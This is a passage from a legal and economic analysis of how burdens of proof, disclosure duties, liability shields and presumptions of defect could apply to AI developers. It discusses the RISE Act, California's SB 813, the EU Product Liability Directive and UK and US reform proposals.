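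where each *c* is that side's cost of proving its own version. Suppose a claimant would have to spend $2 million to prove negligence from the developer's files, while the developer could prove that it took care for $500,000. If 30 percent of the developers in such cases are negligent, the expected cost is $600,000 with the burden on the claimant and $350,000 with it on the developer. The developer should have the burden. If only 10 percent are negligent, the figures are $200,000 and $450,000, and the claimant should keep it.

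Discovery doesn't remove this cost difference, because the defendant already knows which files are useful and the claimant may not. Hay and Spier point out that a claimant who doesn't know may sensibly demand all the files, having no reason to trust the defendant's description of them.

Their model also shows when a court should treat a defendant's silence as evidence. If a defendant has a perfectly reliable video of the event and would lose without showing it, but still withholds it, the court can infer that the video is damaging. This holds whatever standard of proof the court applies.

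Other economists disagree about where the burden of proof should go. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, argues that putting it on the party whose conduct is not in question gives people the best reason to behave well before any dispute. In a suit over a developer's testing, that party would be the claimant. This is a serious argument for the ordinary rule, but it is weakest where discovery works badly, because a claimant who cannot get the evidence cannot use it to punish careless testing.

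### Assumptions that fail for AI

Unraveling depends on the audience knowing that a silent developer has something to disclose. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) explain in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that it fails when silence might mean the company never learned how risky its product was. People outside an AI company seldom know which tests it ran. A developer that doesn't say how its model behaves in long conversations may have terrible test results or none at all. A court that cannot tell which is true will treat the developer more leniently than if it knew the results existed.

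The theory also requires disclosures that others can verify. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that a reputable independent body could vouch for a company's test results. Without one, a developer can show the court its best test and leave out the others. Hay and Spier avoid this problem by assuming that the court sees either all the evidence or none of it, and that both sides already know what it contains, but neither assumption holds in a dispute over ChatGPT's logs.

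Rule 37(e) also limits courts' power to infer that lost records were unfavorable to the party that lost them, and federal courts generally won't draw an adverse inference from a valid claim of privilege.

Finally, these models assume a single audience, but records that would help an AI developer defeat one claim might also help another claimant, a regulator or a competitor. For example, OpenAI could have test results that rebut the Raines' allegations but reveal a different weakness relevant to the states' suits. In the formula, that risk raises *C*, perhaps by far more than the legal bill for the first case.

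### Testing less and writing less down

Developers could also respond to a presumption by creating fewer records. A company that expects a bad test result to hurt it in court may decide not to run the test, and one that needs the result may discuss it by phone instead of writing a memo.

Polinsky and Shavell show how a duty to disclose can reduce testing. In their model, a company can pay to find out how dangerous its product is, and buyers can't tell whether it has done so. When disclosure is voluntary, the company announces good results and hides bad ones. A mandatory rule makes testing less valuable to it because it has to announce both.

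For example, suppose a product earns $12 million if tests show it is safe and $4 million if they show it is dangerous, and the two results are equally likely. Under mandatory disclosure, buyers assume that a silent company hasn't tested its product, and the company earns $7 million. Testing raises its average profit to $8 million, so the company would pay up to $1 million for a test. Under voluntary disclosure, buyers are a little suspicious of silence, and a silent company earns $6 million. A company that tests earns $12 million after a good result and can stay silent and earn $6 million after a bad one, for an average of $9 million, so it would pay up to $3 million for a test. If the test costs $2 million, the company would run it only if it could keep a bad result secret.

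Voluntary disclosure can lead companies to test more, but it also lets them hide bad results. Polinsky and Shavell find that when companies are not liable for harm, either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for the public, depending on whether the extra favorable results produced under voluntary disclosure are worth more than the bad results it conceals. The same is true under negligence law, because companies in the model take enough care to avoid liability. Under strict liability, where a company pays for harm however careful it was, the choice of rule makes no difference, because buyers know they will be compensated and the company includes the expected cost in its price.

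The strict liability result holds only if victims are always fully compensated. Money cannot fully compensate a family for a death, and many people harmed by an AI system will never prove the cause. Some victims also did not buy the product, such as the woman whose former boyfriend allegedly harassed her with ChatGPT's encouragement. The negligence version of the model is probably the better guide for AI.

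The model shows that a chilling effect on testing is possible, but not how large it would be. AI developers also test to learn whether their systems work and because business customers ask for results, so I expect few to abandon ordinary release testing.

Developers are most likely to skip tests for rare failures that could lead to a lawsuit but hardly affect sales. Writing less down is also easier than testing less, because the developer still learns what the tests show.

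### When missing tests count against the developer

Courts can reduce a developer's incentive to skip tests by treating a missing test as evidence of carelessness. American product law already does this to some extent. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert and found that they had a duty to test their products. A manufacturer could not plead ignorance of a danger that reasonable tests would have revealed.

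The example from the start of this section shows how the treatment of untested products affects a developer's decision to test. Suppose a test costs $500,000, is equally likely to produce favorable or unfavorable records, and does not change the product. Under the presumption, a developer that tests expects to pay $3 million if the records are favorable and $7 million if they are not, for an average of $5.5 million including the test. If a developer with no tests has only a 30 percent chance of losing in court, it expects to pay $3 million and is better off not testing. If the court instead treats it like a developer that withholds records, it expects to pay $7 million without testing, so it tests.

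A presumption that applies only to existing records could make testing worse. To avoid this, it must also cover tests that a careful developer would have run, and someone must decide which tests those are. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that AI developers have no clear standards of this kind. Haykel suggests a presumption of liability if the claimant shows that an AI agent caused harm because it departed from published, peer-reviewed reliability methods or industry best practices. The developer could rebut the presumption by showing that it met the applicable standards or, where none exist, had reasonable safeguards.

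That would give developers a reason to run the standard tests, but a claimant may need the developer's records to show the departure. Legislators could instead require particular tests. Polinsky and Shavell write that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly control how much companies test. But they doubt that regulators know enough to do this, citing American bicycle rules, which require brake tests for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

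### Shields for developers that disclose

A liability shield lowers the developer's chance of losing after disclosure. If the shield gives complete immunity, *q* falls to zero and the developer discloses whenever *C* is less than *rD*. The records' contents no longer affect the decision, so a shield could lead developers to disclose unfavorable records that they would withhold under a presumption. In the example without a presumption, a developer with complete immunity would spend $1 million on disclosure to avoid an expected loss of $2 million on a $20 million claim, even if its records were very unfavorable.

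When a developer gets a liability shield in exchange for disclosure, the injured person loses the claim. The shield can also reduce access to evidence, because a case that ends early never reaches discovery. The public learns more only if the documents the developer must publish reveal more than those a lawsuit would have uncovered.

### The RISE Act

U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* in June 2025. The bill would protect developers from civil liability for errors their AI products make when licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use them to serve clients. Lummis's office argues that current rules expose developers to legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differences between states discourage investment.

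Before releasing the product, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification, and keep both up to date. The model card would cover training data sources, evaluation methods, performance, limitations and safeguards, and would have to be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers". The model specification would include the hidden instructions the product receives, any guiding document used in training, and the instructions given to people who rate its answers. The developer would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations and failures.

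The developer could redact trade secrets from the specification only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would have 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new type of failure. If missing this deadline caused harm, the developer would lose its immunity for that harm. The shield would not cover recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

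If a radiologist missed a tumor after relying on an AI program whose developer had met the shield's conditions, the patient could sue the radiologist but not the developer. The shield would not affect the Raines' case, because their son was not a professional serving a client.

These conditions would make public some material that developers often keep private, especially the instructions for raters. But a model card only describes tests, and the bill would not require the developer to publish raw results, incident logs or release memos, or to let an independent auditor examine the model.

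The bill also names no agency or auditor to check what developers publish. Disputes would go to judges only after someone had been harmed and the developer had claimed immunity. A patient might argue that the developer found the flaw more than 30 days before the injury and never updated its model card. To prove that, the patient would need the developer's dated test results, so judges would have to decide how much discovery to allow on whether the shield applies. If they allowed none, developers would be left to judge their own compliance with the shield's conditions.

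Under the 30-day rule, the period starts when the developer "discovers" a failure, so a developer that stops looking for failures after release has nothing to update. A deadline based on when reasonable monitoring would have found the failure would remove much of this advantage.

Haykel criticizes the bill for relying on disclosure practices that are still changing, which could leave professionals with incomplete or outdated information. Comparing disclosures with those of industry peers makes this worse, since a weak model card could qualify if competitors' cards were just as weak. Haykel also notes that participation is voluntary, so developers with the most dangerous products might stay out. They would remain open to lawsuits, but claimants would have the usual difficulty proving their cases.

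The bill has not advanced. PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *RISE Act of 2025*, still listed it with the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation in June 2026, after the bill's stated effective date of December 1, 2025. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### California's SB 813

California considered a broader shield that depended on an outside audit. Under the March 2025 version of Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, the state attorney general would have approved private organizations to certify AI models and applications. A product's certification at the time of an injury would have been a defense to claims for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

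An outside audit fixes one weakness of the RISE Act, because someone other than the developer examines the product before anyone is hurt. But the certifiers would have competed for the developers' business. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), warned that this could lead to a "race to the bottom", with certifiers lowering their standards to attract clients. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself.

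The committee also thought the shield would give companies a reason to avoid learning about dangers, since only intentional misconduct would end their protection. In its example, a company buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. A car kills a pedestrian, and the family cannot recover damages from the company or the developer. A liability shield can therefore discourage testing, just as a duty to disclose can.

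Supporters, including a group of academics and civil society experts, replied that independent specialists could update safety standards faster than a government agency. The Consumer Attorneys of California answered that a developer can already tell a court it followed good standards, and the court can decide whether they were adequate. This is a strong point against full immunity, because a careful developer can still use the audit as evidence without it binding a victim who had no part in it.

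McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care. A claimant could have overcome the presumption with contrary evidence, which would usually have had to come from the developer's files. The case could at least have continued to discovery instead of ending with immunity.

Later amendments also removed the presumption, as the bill's successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed changes in August 2026 clarifying that developers would not need an audit to operate in the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the law as a voluntary framework that takes effect on January 1.

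| Proposal | What the developer must do | Protection it receives | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (bill) | Publish and update a model card and specification | Immunity for errors in professional use, unless reckless or willful | Nobody before a lawsuit |
| SB 813, March 2025 | Get the product certified | Defense to injury and property claims, unless intentional | Private certifier |
| SB 813, May 2025 | Get the product certified | Rebuttable presumption of due care | Private certifier |
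| SB 813 as enacted | Nothing; audits are voluntary | None; a court may consider an audit | State-approved auditor, if the developer hires one |

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for approving auditors. Developers can pay auditors market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the audit's result. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that a developer was audited under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

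That phrase could help claimants get records. If a developer tells the jury that it passed an audit, the claimant has a good argument for seeing the full report and the auditor's working papers. Courts have not yet interpreted the provision, and developers may still object that the papers contain trade secrets. The law is less helpful against a developer that never had an audit, because it does not specify what a court should infer from the lack of one.

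### Smaller shields

Partial protection from liability can encourage disclosure. Haykel suggests capping the damages that an audited developer could owe, or giving it immunity only against customers who agreed to use its product. Bystanders could still sue for their full losses. NTIA reported that commenters on its accountability inquiry proposed protecting researchers, and perhaps some auditors, from liability when they evaluate AI systems in good faith. This would help people examine products without reducing what the developer owes to anyone it harms.

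A cap could also work together with a presumption. In the original $10 million example, suppose that a developer that opens its records can owe at most $3 million. Disclosure would then cost the developer with unfavorable records $3.7 million on average. It would still withhold them without a presumption, because secrecy would cost only $1 million, but the presumption raises the cost of secrecy to $7 million, so the developer would disclose. The claimant would receive $2.7 million on average instead of $7 million, but an independent auditor would see the unfavorable records.

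## Presumptions of defect when evidence is withheld or too hard to obtain

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires courts in the European Union to presume that a product was defective if its developer fails to give relevant evidence to someone the product has injured. The rule applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. The directive replaces one from 1985 and expressly lists software as a product. Developers of AI systems count as manufacturers and must pay for harm caused by a defect in their product even if they were not at fault.

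A directive requires national parliaments to pass matching laws. The articles of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) are binding, while the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs printed before them, only guide courts on how to read the articles.

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Article 9 lets courts order disclosure, and Article 10 adds presumptions for cases where disclosure fails or does not settle the matter. In a hypothetical case, Lena, a bookkeeper in Germany, uses a companion chatbot that an American developer released in February 2027. Over four months of very long conversations, the chatbot agrees with her growing belief that her neighbors are spying on her. A psychiatrist diagnoses a psychotic disorder, and she spends six weeks in a hospital and loses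 €9,000 in wages.

### Which claims qualify

Lena can claim because she is a natural person and the directive covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health". The recitals describe this as certified harm that affects someone's general state of health and could require treatment, so distress alone is not enough. She can also claim her lost wages. German law determines whether she can recover anything for pain and suffering.

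The other kinds of damage are death, physical injury, damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. The recitals rule out claims based only on financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination, so these rules would not help Derek Mobley challenge his job rejections or The New York Times challenge copying. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. A developer cannot use its terms of service to limit what it owes an injured person.

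The developer's best argument on scope is that words harmed Lena, and information is not a product under the directive's recitals. In a 2021 case against the Austrian newspaper Krone, the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmful health tip did not make the newspaper a defective product. Lena would answer that AI systems, including cloud-based ones, are products under the recitals, and that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected, harmful behavior. Her position seems stronger because the chatbot composed its replies in response to her for months. But no court has decided the point under the new directive.

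Because liability does not depend on fault, Lena needs different records than the Raines do. She has to show that the chatbot was less safe than the public was entitled to expect, whatever the developer knew. Test results are directly relevant to that, but a memo recording who approved the release may not be, so a court could refuse to order its disclosure.

### Getting a disclosure order

Under Article 9, Lena must first present facts and evidence that make her claim plausible, such as her transcripts, the psychiatrist's certificate and any published figures on how the chatbot behaves in long conversations. An American complaint, by contrast, can survive on well-chosen allegations. The directive does not define plausibility. If national courts set a high threshold, claimants would face the Catch-22 again.

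Once Lena's claim is plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", but only what is necessary and proportionate. A request for every safety record would probably fail, because the European Parliament and Council want courts to prevent "non-specific searches". Lena would do better to ask for the results of tests of long conversations with delusional users, the safety flags on her own account and reports of similar incidents.

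Unlike an American claimant, who normally gets documents as they already exist, Lena can ask for new ones. The recitals let a court require the developer to create them by compiling or classifying the evidence it has. Article 9 also lets the court require a form that is easy to understand. Lena could therefore ask for a table of test results by conversation length instead of thousands of raw logs. These powers do not seem to cover new tests, so a developer that never tested long conversations would have no results to compile.

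Trade secrets do not block disclosure, but the court has to weigh them. At a minimum, it must be able to restrict access to documents and hearings, or to allow access only to redacted versions. If the developer's thresholds for flagging a conversation are secret, the judge might let Lena's lawyer and one expert examine them and hold that part of the hearing in private.

Legal advice also has some protection, but less than in the United States. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, warns that many member states do not treat communications with in-house lawyers as privileged. A developer that copied Workday's approach and had its in-house lawyers direct its tests might have to disclose the tests in those states.

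The developer can also ask Lena for evidence if it shows why it needs that evidence to defend itself. The evidence might include her earlier medical records or conversations with other chatbots.

The phrase "at the defendant's disposal" can limit the evidence Lena gets when the developer is outside the EU. Article 8 allows her to sue the importer or the developer's authorized representative in the EU, but that company may have no access to the test results. She should sue the developer itself if she can. National law determines whether she can get evidence from anyone who is not a defendant.

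### If the developer refuses

If the developer does not disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the chatbot was defective. Lena does not have to show bad faith. The directive is stricter here than Rule 37(e), which allows an adverse inference only for intentional loss.

The presumption covers the defect but not the cause of the claimant's illness. The developer could withhold its files, accept that a court will treat the chatbot as defective, and argue that she would have become ill anyway. Another part of Article 10 may help her, because it presumes the causal link if the defect is "established" and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it. The recitals base this mainly on similar cases, which are easier to find for battery fires than for a new kind of psychiatric injury. The developer might also argue that a presumed defect is not an established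 one. That reading would greatly weaken the penalty for withholding evidence, but the text does not exclude it.

Deleted records are another gap. A developer can reasonably argue that it has not failed to disclose a log it deleted a year earlier, because the log is no longer at its disposal. The directive sets no general period for keeping records. Its recitals leave other penalties for disobeying a disclosure order to national law, which might give Lena a remedy for destroyed evidence.

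The developer can rebut every presumption in Article 10. The directive does not specify how much evidence this takes, but in German civil procedure a party generally has to prove the opposite of what the law presumes, not just raise doubts about it. The developer could run the same version of the chatbot on Lena's messages and show that it reliably challenged her beliefs and directed her to help, but this would disclose much of the evidence it had withheld.

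### Other ways to trigger a presumption

Claimants can also benefit from a presumption when the developer has disclosed everything.

| Trigger | What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld evidence | A plausible claim, and the defendant's failure to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| Breach of a safety rule | The product breaks a mandatory rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred | Defect |
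| Obvious malfunction | The malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | Defect |
| Typical damage | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Excessive difficulty | Proof is excessively difficult, and the defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The presumption for breaking a safety rule is useful only if a suitable rule applies. One example in the recitals is a product that cannot log its operation although the law requires it to. The EU's AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk, such as some hiring tools, but a companion chatbot would not normally be one of them. Lawmakers have also postponed a core part of the Act. Lena may therefore find few mandatory rules to cite.

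An obvious malfunction is one that nobody could sensibly dispute, such as a glass bottle exploding in someone's hand. A chatbot answering an ordinary question with instructions for self-harm might qualify. Lena's chatbot was agreeable for months, which is harder to call a malfunction because many customers want an agreeable companion.

### What "likely" demands

The last presumption in the table is probably the most important for AI. It applies when a claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the defect or the causal link, especially because of technical or scientific complexity. The recitals mention machine learning and claims that would require explaining "the inner workings of an AI system". Lena has to argue that the difficulty exists, but she does not have to prove it or explain which features of the chatbot cause it.

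The claimant must also show that the defect or the causal link is likely, depending on which one she cannot prove. The directive sets no percentage for "likely". According to the European Parliament and Council, national law often requires a high degree of probability, and applying that standard in such cases would undermine the right to compensation. "Likely" must therefore mean a lower standard.

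Suppose Lena's evidence would convince a judge that the chatbot was 60 percent likely to be defective. She would lose under an ordinary standard that required close to 90 percent, but she could probably use the presumption. The effect is much less clear in Ireland, where the ordinary civil standard is already "more likely than not". The presumption adds almost nothing there if "likely" means the same thing, but if it means less, an Irish court would sometimes have to presume a defect that is probably not there. The EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to decide which meaning applies.

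Under Article 10, this presumption can apply "despite the disclosure of evidence". Even if a developer handed over a saved model and all its test results, experts might be unable to explain why the model gave a particular reply. Without this rule, a developer could defeat a claim by disclosing a huge amount of data that nobody could interpret.

Suppose Lena's developer complies with the order, and its results show that the chatbot challenged delusional beliefs in 94 percent of short test conversations but only 61 percent of long ones. A judge could find a defect from this alone, since long conversations are a foreseeable use of a companion chatbot and, under the recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Even if the judge still has doubts, perhaps because the test conversations differed a lot from Lena's, the results at least make a defect likely.

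Causation is harder to prove. Lena could point out that her symptoms got worse as the conversations grew longer, and a psychiatrist could testify that constant agreement can strengthen a delusion. The court may then presume the causal link too. To rebut that presumption, the developer might use her medical records to show that the illness began before she opened an account.

The developer could also argue that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the chatbot. It would have to prove this based on scientific knowledge as a whole, not just its own. Its own test results would defeat the argument. It also could not avoid liability by proving that a later software update introduced the defect, because it controls the updates.

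### Developers' objections to the directive

A developer can fairly object that two likely facts may not make a likely claim. If there is a 60 percent chance that the chatbot was defective and, assuming it was, a 60 percent chance that the defect caused Lena's illness, then the chance that both are true is

$$0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$$

A court could presume both defect and causation and order compensation even if the developer probably did not cause the harm. American civil law has a similar problem because juries usually consider each element separately. The developer can try to rebut the presumptions, and it can run tests on the model that the claimant cannot. But it may also be unable to explain the model's behavior, and then the presumptions will usually decide the outcome.

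The directive may also give developers too little incentive to open their files. A developer that discloses everything can still face a presumption of defect, which raises *q*, the incentive formula's term for its chance of losing after disclosure. But it is better off than a developer that refuses to disclose, because Lena must still show that the defect is likely.

Companies also worry about the cost of disclosure and the risk of leaks. A small developer may find it cheaper to settle a weak claim than to compile test results for a court, and a confidentiality order cannot undo a leak. The proportionality rule should help with cost, provided judges are willing to reject vague requests. Many judges have little experience with disclosure on this scale, so rulings could be inconsistent for the first few years.

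### Earlier models that developers later update

The directive applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The original text said after December 9, which would have left products released on December 9 under neither the old rules nor the new ones. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so the 1985 directive still governs that version in Europe. Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small software businesses, that this directive has no equivalent of the new disclosure order or presumptions, and that lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software.

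An update can bring an older model under the new rules if it amounts to a "substantial modification". If product safety law defines that term, its definition applies. Otherwise, the update must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the level of risk. Under the recitals, the modified product counts as newly released on the day of the change, and the same principle applies to an AI system that changes through continuous learning.

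Suppose a developer releases a homework assistant in November 2026 and turns it into a companion with permanent memory in March 2027. The change gives the product a new purpose and probably increases the risk of emotional dependence, so the companion should count as a new product unless the developer foresaw the change in its initial risk assessment. An update that only corrects spelling mistakes would leave the assistant under the old law.

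This gives developers a reason to list as many future changes as possible in that first assessment. It also creates another Catch-22. A claimant may need the assessment to show that the new directive applies, but Article 9 grants disclosure only for claims under the directive. A sensible court would order the developer to produce the assessment once the claimant shows that a substantial modification is plausible.

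For physical goods, European Commission guidance treats each unit as a separate product, so a toaster sold for the first time in 2027 falls under the new rules even if its design dates from 2020. It is less clear whether the rules cover a chatbot hosted on the developer's servers, because it has no separate units. A person who opens an account in 2027 might argue that the developer supplied the product to them that year, but the developer could reply that it placed the service on the market only once.

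### Which countries have passed the law

Member states have until December 9, 2026, to bring their laws into line, and many seem likely to miss the deadline. Reed Smith grouped all 27 by their progress in late summer.

| Progress in late summer 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law completed | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
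| First steps taken | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since adopted the new law. Its parliament, the Bundestag, passed it on October 8, and the government published it on October 27. The Netherlands and Slovakia were also on course to adopt theirs in the fall.

Austria is late in replacing its 1988 product liability law. Its justice ministry sent parliament a draft replacement on October 23 and took comments until November 12, but Januschewsky reports that the government had still not introduced a bill by December 4. The draft would apply to products released after December 8, 2026.

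Delay matters because a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If Lena lived in Vienna and sued before Austria passed its law, the judge would have to interpret existing Austrian law in line with the directive as far as possible, but could not invent a presumption that law does not contain. She might later claim compensation from the Austrian state for its delay, but that would take a second lawsuit and would not make the developer disclose its files.

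National laws may also differ, even though the directive generally forbids stricter or looser rules. Proposals in Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording than "excessive" for how difficult proof must be, so claimants there might obtain the presumption more easily. Courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this. Finland also plans to keep denying manufacturers the defense that nobody could have discovered the defect, as the directive expressly permits. Some countries are writing new disclosure rules, while others rely at least partly on their existing procedures. Belgium's government has acknowledged that the directive goes further than its current rules on producing documents.

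### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Job applicants and borrowers need a different law, because product liability does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed one, the AI Liability Directive. It would have applied to claims by individuals or companies that someone's fault had caused harm through an AI system, as long as national law compensated that kind of damage.

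The proposal would have let people seek evidence about a high-risk AI system before suing. They would first have had to ask the company for the evidence and then show a court that their claim was plausible. A court could also have ordered the company to preserve the evidence. If a defendant disobeyed an order to disclose or preserve evidence, the court would have presumed the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The product liability directive leaves disclosure before a lawsuit to national law.

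A second presumption concerned causation. If the claimant established the defendant's fault and showed that the system's output had caused the damage, the court could presume that the fault had led to the output, provided this was reasonably likely. For example, an applicant rejected by a bank's credit-scoring system would not have had to trace the rejection to the bank's earlier failure to check the system for bias. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove.

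Hacker (2022) argued for strict liability when an AI system that should never hurt anyone, such as an autonomous car or a medical AI program, causes harm. A credit-scoring model necessarily harms some people by rejecting them, so Hacker argued that its developer should face only rebuttable presumptions. On that view, the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive removed the more suitable rule for scoring and ranking systems without replacing it.

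The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. On October 22, 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to revive it (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a new liability act that would also cover how companies test and develop AI. Arba Kokalari, from the center-right, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. These parties normally support the same Commission president, so it is uncertain whether a new proposal would win a majority.

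Kokalari's argument is weak on compensation because the AI Act lets regulators fine a company but gives an injured person no claim for damages and no right to see the company's test results. Developers could object more persuasively that, after a physical injury, the withdrawn proposal would have exposed them to two overlapping sets of disclosure rules, one for fault-based claims and one for no-fault claims. They could also complain that people might search their files before deciding whether to sue. A narrower law limited to discrimination and financial loss would avoid most of the overlap.

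Not every developer opposes new liability rules. Stanciuc notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman has floated a framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. That framework would not help rejected job applicants.

### The Law Commission's proposal in the United Kingdom

The Law Commission, which advises Parliament on reforming the law of England and Wales, provisionally proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect for product liability cases with "exceptional evidential difficulties". Its consultation *Product liability*, which opened on October 8, 2026, pairs the presumption with a risk-sharing mechanism. The Commission also wants product liability law to cover all software and AI systems. Britain's main product liability law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, covers AI built into a physical product, but whether it also covers software supplied on its own is unsettled,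 as CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains.

The trigger resembles the EU's presumption for excessive difficulty, although the word "exceptional" suggests that judges would use it less often. The commission's main proposals do not include a presumption against defendants that withhold evidence. English courts have less need for one because each side in a large civil case must normally disclose important documents, including those that damage its case. Judges can punish a party that refuses.

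A developer might object that it cannot tell in advance which cases are exceptional. If courts treated every machine learning dispute as exceptionally difficult, the presumption would become the normal rule for AI. The commission could reduce this risk by requiring claimants to use disclosure first and then identify what they still cannot prove.

The consultation closes on January 14, 2027, and the commission expects to make its final recommendations late that year. Parliament would then have to pass a law. But Northern Ireland was due to adopt the EU directive by December 9, 2026, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*. For some time, a person injured by a chatbot in Belfast could therefore have stronger rights to evidence than one injured in London.

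### Proposals in the United States

Under the "malfunction doctrine," American courts allow but do not require juries to infer a defect from some accidents. When the steering on a new car fails, for example, the driver may not have to identify the faulty part if such failures ordinarily result from a defect and nothing else fully explains the crash.

Hiller and Sewell, two American business law scholars, proposed a stronger rule in 2025. Courts would presume that an AI system had malfunctioned if it was advanced, opaque and used to make consequential decisions about individuals. The developer or vendor could rebut the presumption by explaining how the system reached its decisions. Hiller and Sewell designed the rule to address bias, and they apply it to a current lawsuit over AI in hiring. A rejected applicant could use the rule without first obtaining the developer's test data, so it would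 help with the kind of claim that the EU directive excludes.

However, the trigger is very broad. Under Article 10, a claimant must point to withheld evidence, a broken rule, an obvious failure or a likely defect. Under this proposal, a system's opacity would trigger the presumption without evidence that anything went wrong. Nearly every large AI model is opaque, so developers could object that the law would presume all of these models defective, even one used in a hiring tool that had passed rigorous bias tests. Developers might also be unable to give the explanation the court wants. A better rule would let them rebut the presumption with sound test results, even if they could not explain each of the system's decisions.

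The presumption might also be weaker in federal court than it appears. Under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a presumption normally requires the other side only to produce some evidence against it, and the claimant still has to persuade the court. A developer could produce one favorable bias study and leave the applicant with much the same burden as before. The study would still reveal more than Workday's applicants have obtained from its lawyers' tests, but the developer would choose which study to disclose. Congress could strengthen the presumption by requiring the developer to prove that the system worked properly.

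In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan would instead extend the malfunction doctrine to negligence claims, with the model's behavior as the trigger. This is easier to defend because the claimant must show that the model did something seriously wrong, but it would be less help to a job applicant who sees only a rejection email.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, warns against treating every AI-caused harm as a malfunction. If a safety feature counted as defective whenever it failed to do what its developer intended, developers would pay what Geistfeld calls a "perfection tax" on features that can never work every time, while a developer with no safeguards would not face this liability. Geistfeld would ask whether the product was more dangerous than adequately warned consumers would expect. The perfection tax is a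 good reason to reject a presumption of defect based on harm alone, but it has less force against a presumption that applies when a developer withholds evidence, because the developer can avoid it by disclosing what it has.

A bill introduced in Congress in September 2025 takes a more conventional approach, leaving the burden of proof with the claimant. The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product. For a design claim, the claimant would generally have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk.

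That is difficult to show without training records. Unlike EU law, the bill does not presume a defect when a developer withholds evidence, so claimants would depend on ordinary discovery and the penalties for failing to comply with it. The bill would mainly improve access to records earlier in a case, because a developer could no longer seek dismissal by arguing that software is not a product.

Developers can object that the bill would add federal lawsuits to those they already face under state law, because it would let states keep or enact stronger protections. They can also argue that hindsight makes an alternative design look easier than it was, and that a safeguard that prevents one harm may make the product worse for everyone else. The alternative-design test addresses much of this second objection, since the claimant must show that the other design was reasonable. Like the RISE Act,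 the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

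## Presumptions about what a model was trained on

The EU's product liability directive does not cover copying, so its presumptions do not help authors, musicians and publishers who think a developer trained a model on their work. Rights holders need training records to show that a particular song or book was in the dataset. Two bills, the TRAIN Act in the United States and a French bill by Senator Laure Darcos, would let them rely on a presumption when they cannot get those records. Neither had become law by early December 2026.

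### Why copying is hard to prove

It can be hard to prove that a developer trained a model on a particular work. A photographer who finds a stolen picture on a website can take a screenshot, but a copy in a training dataset is on private servers, and the model may never produce anything recognizably like it. Even a close resemblance can be ambiguous, because a music generator might have learned from the song itself, a cover version or many similar songs. The French law firm Dreyfus also points out that several companies may have assembled the dataset.

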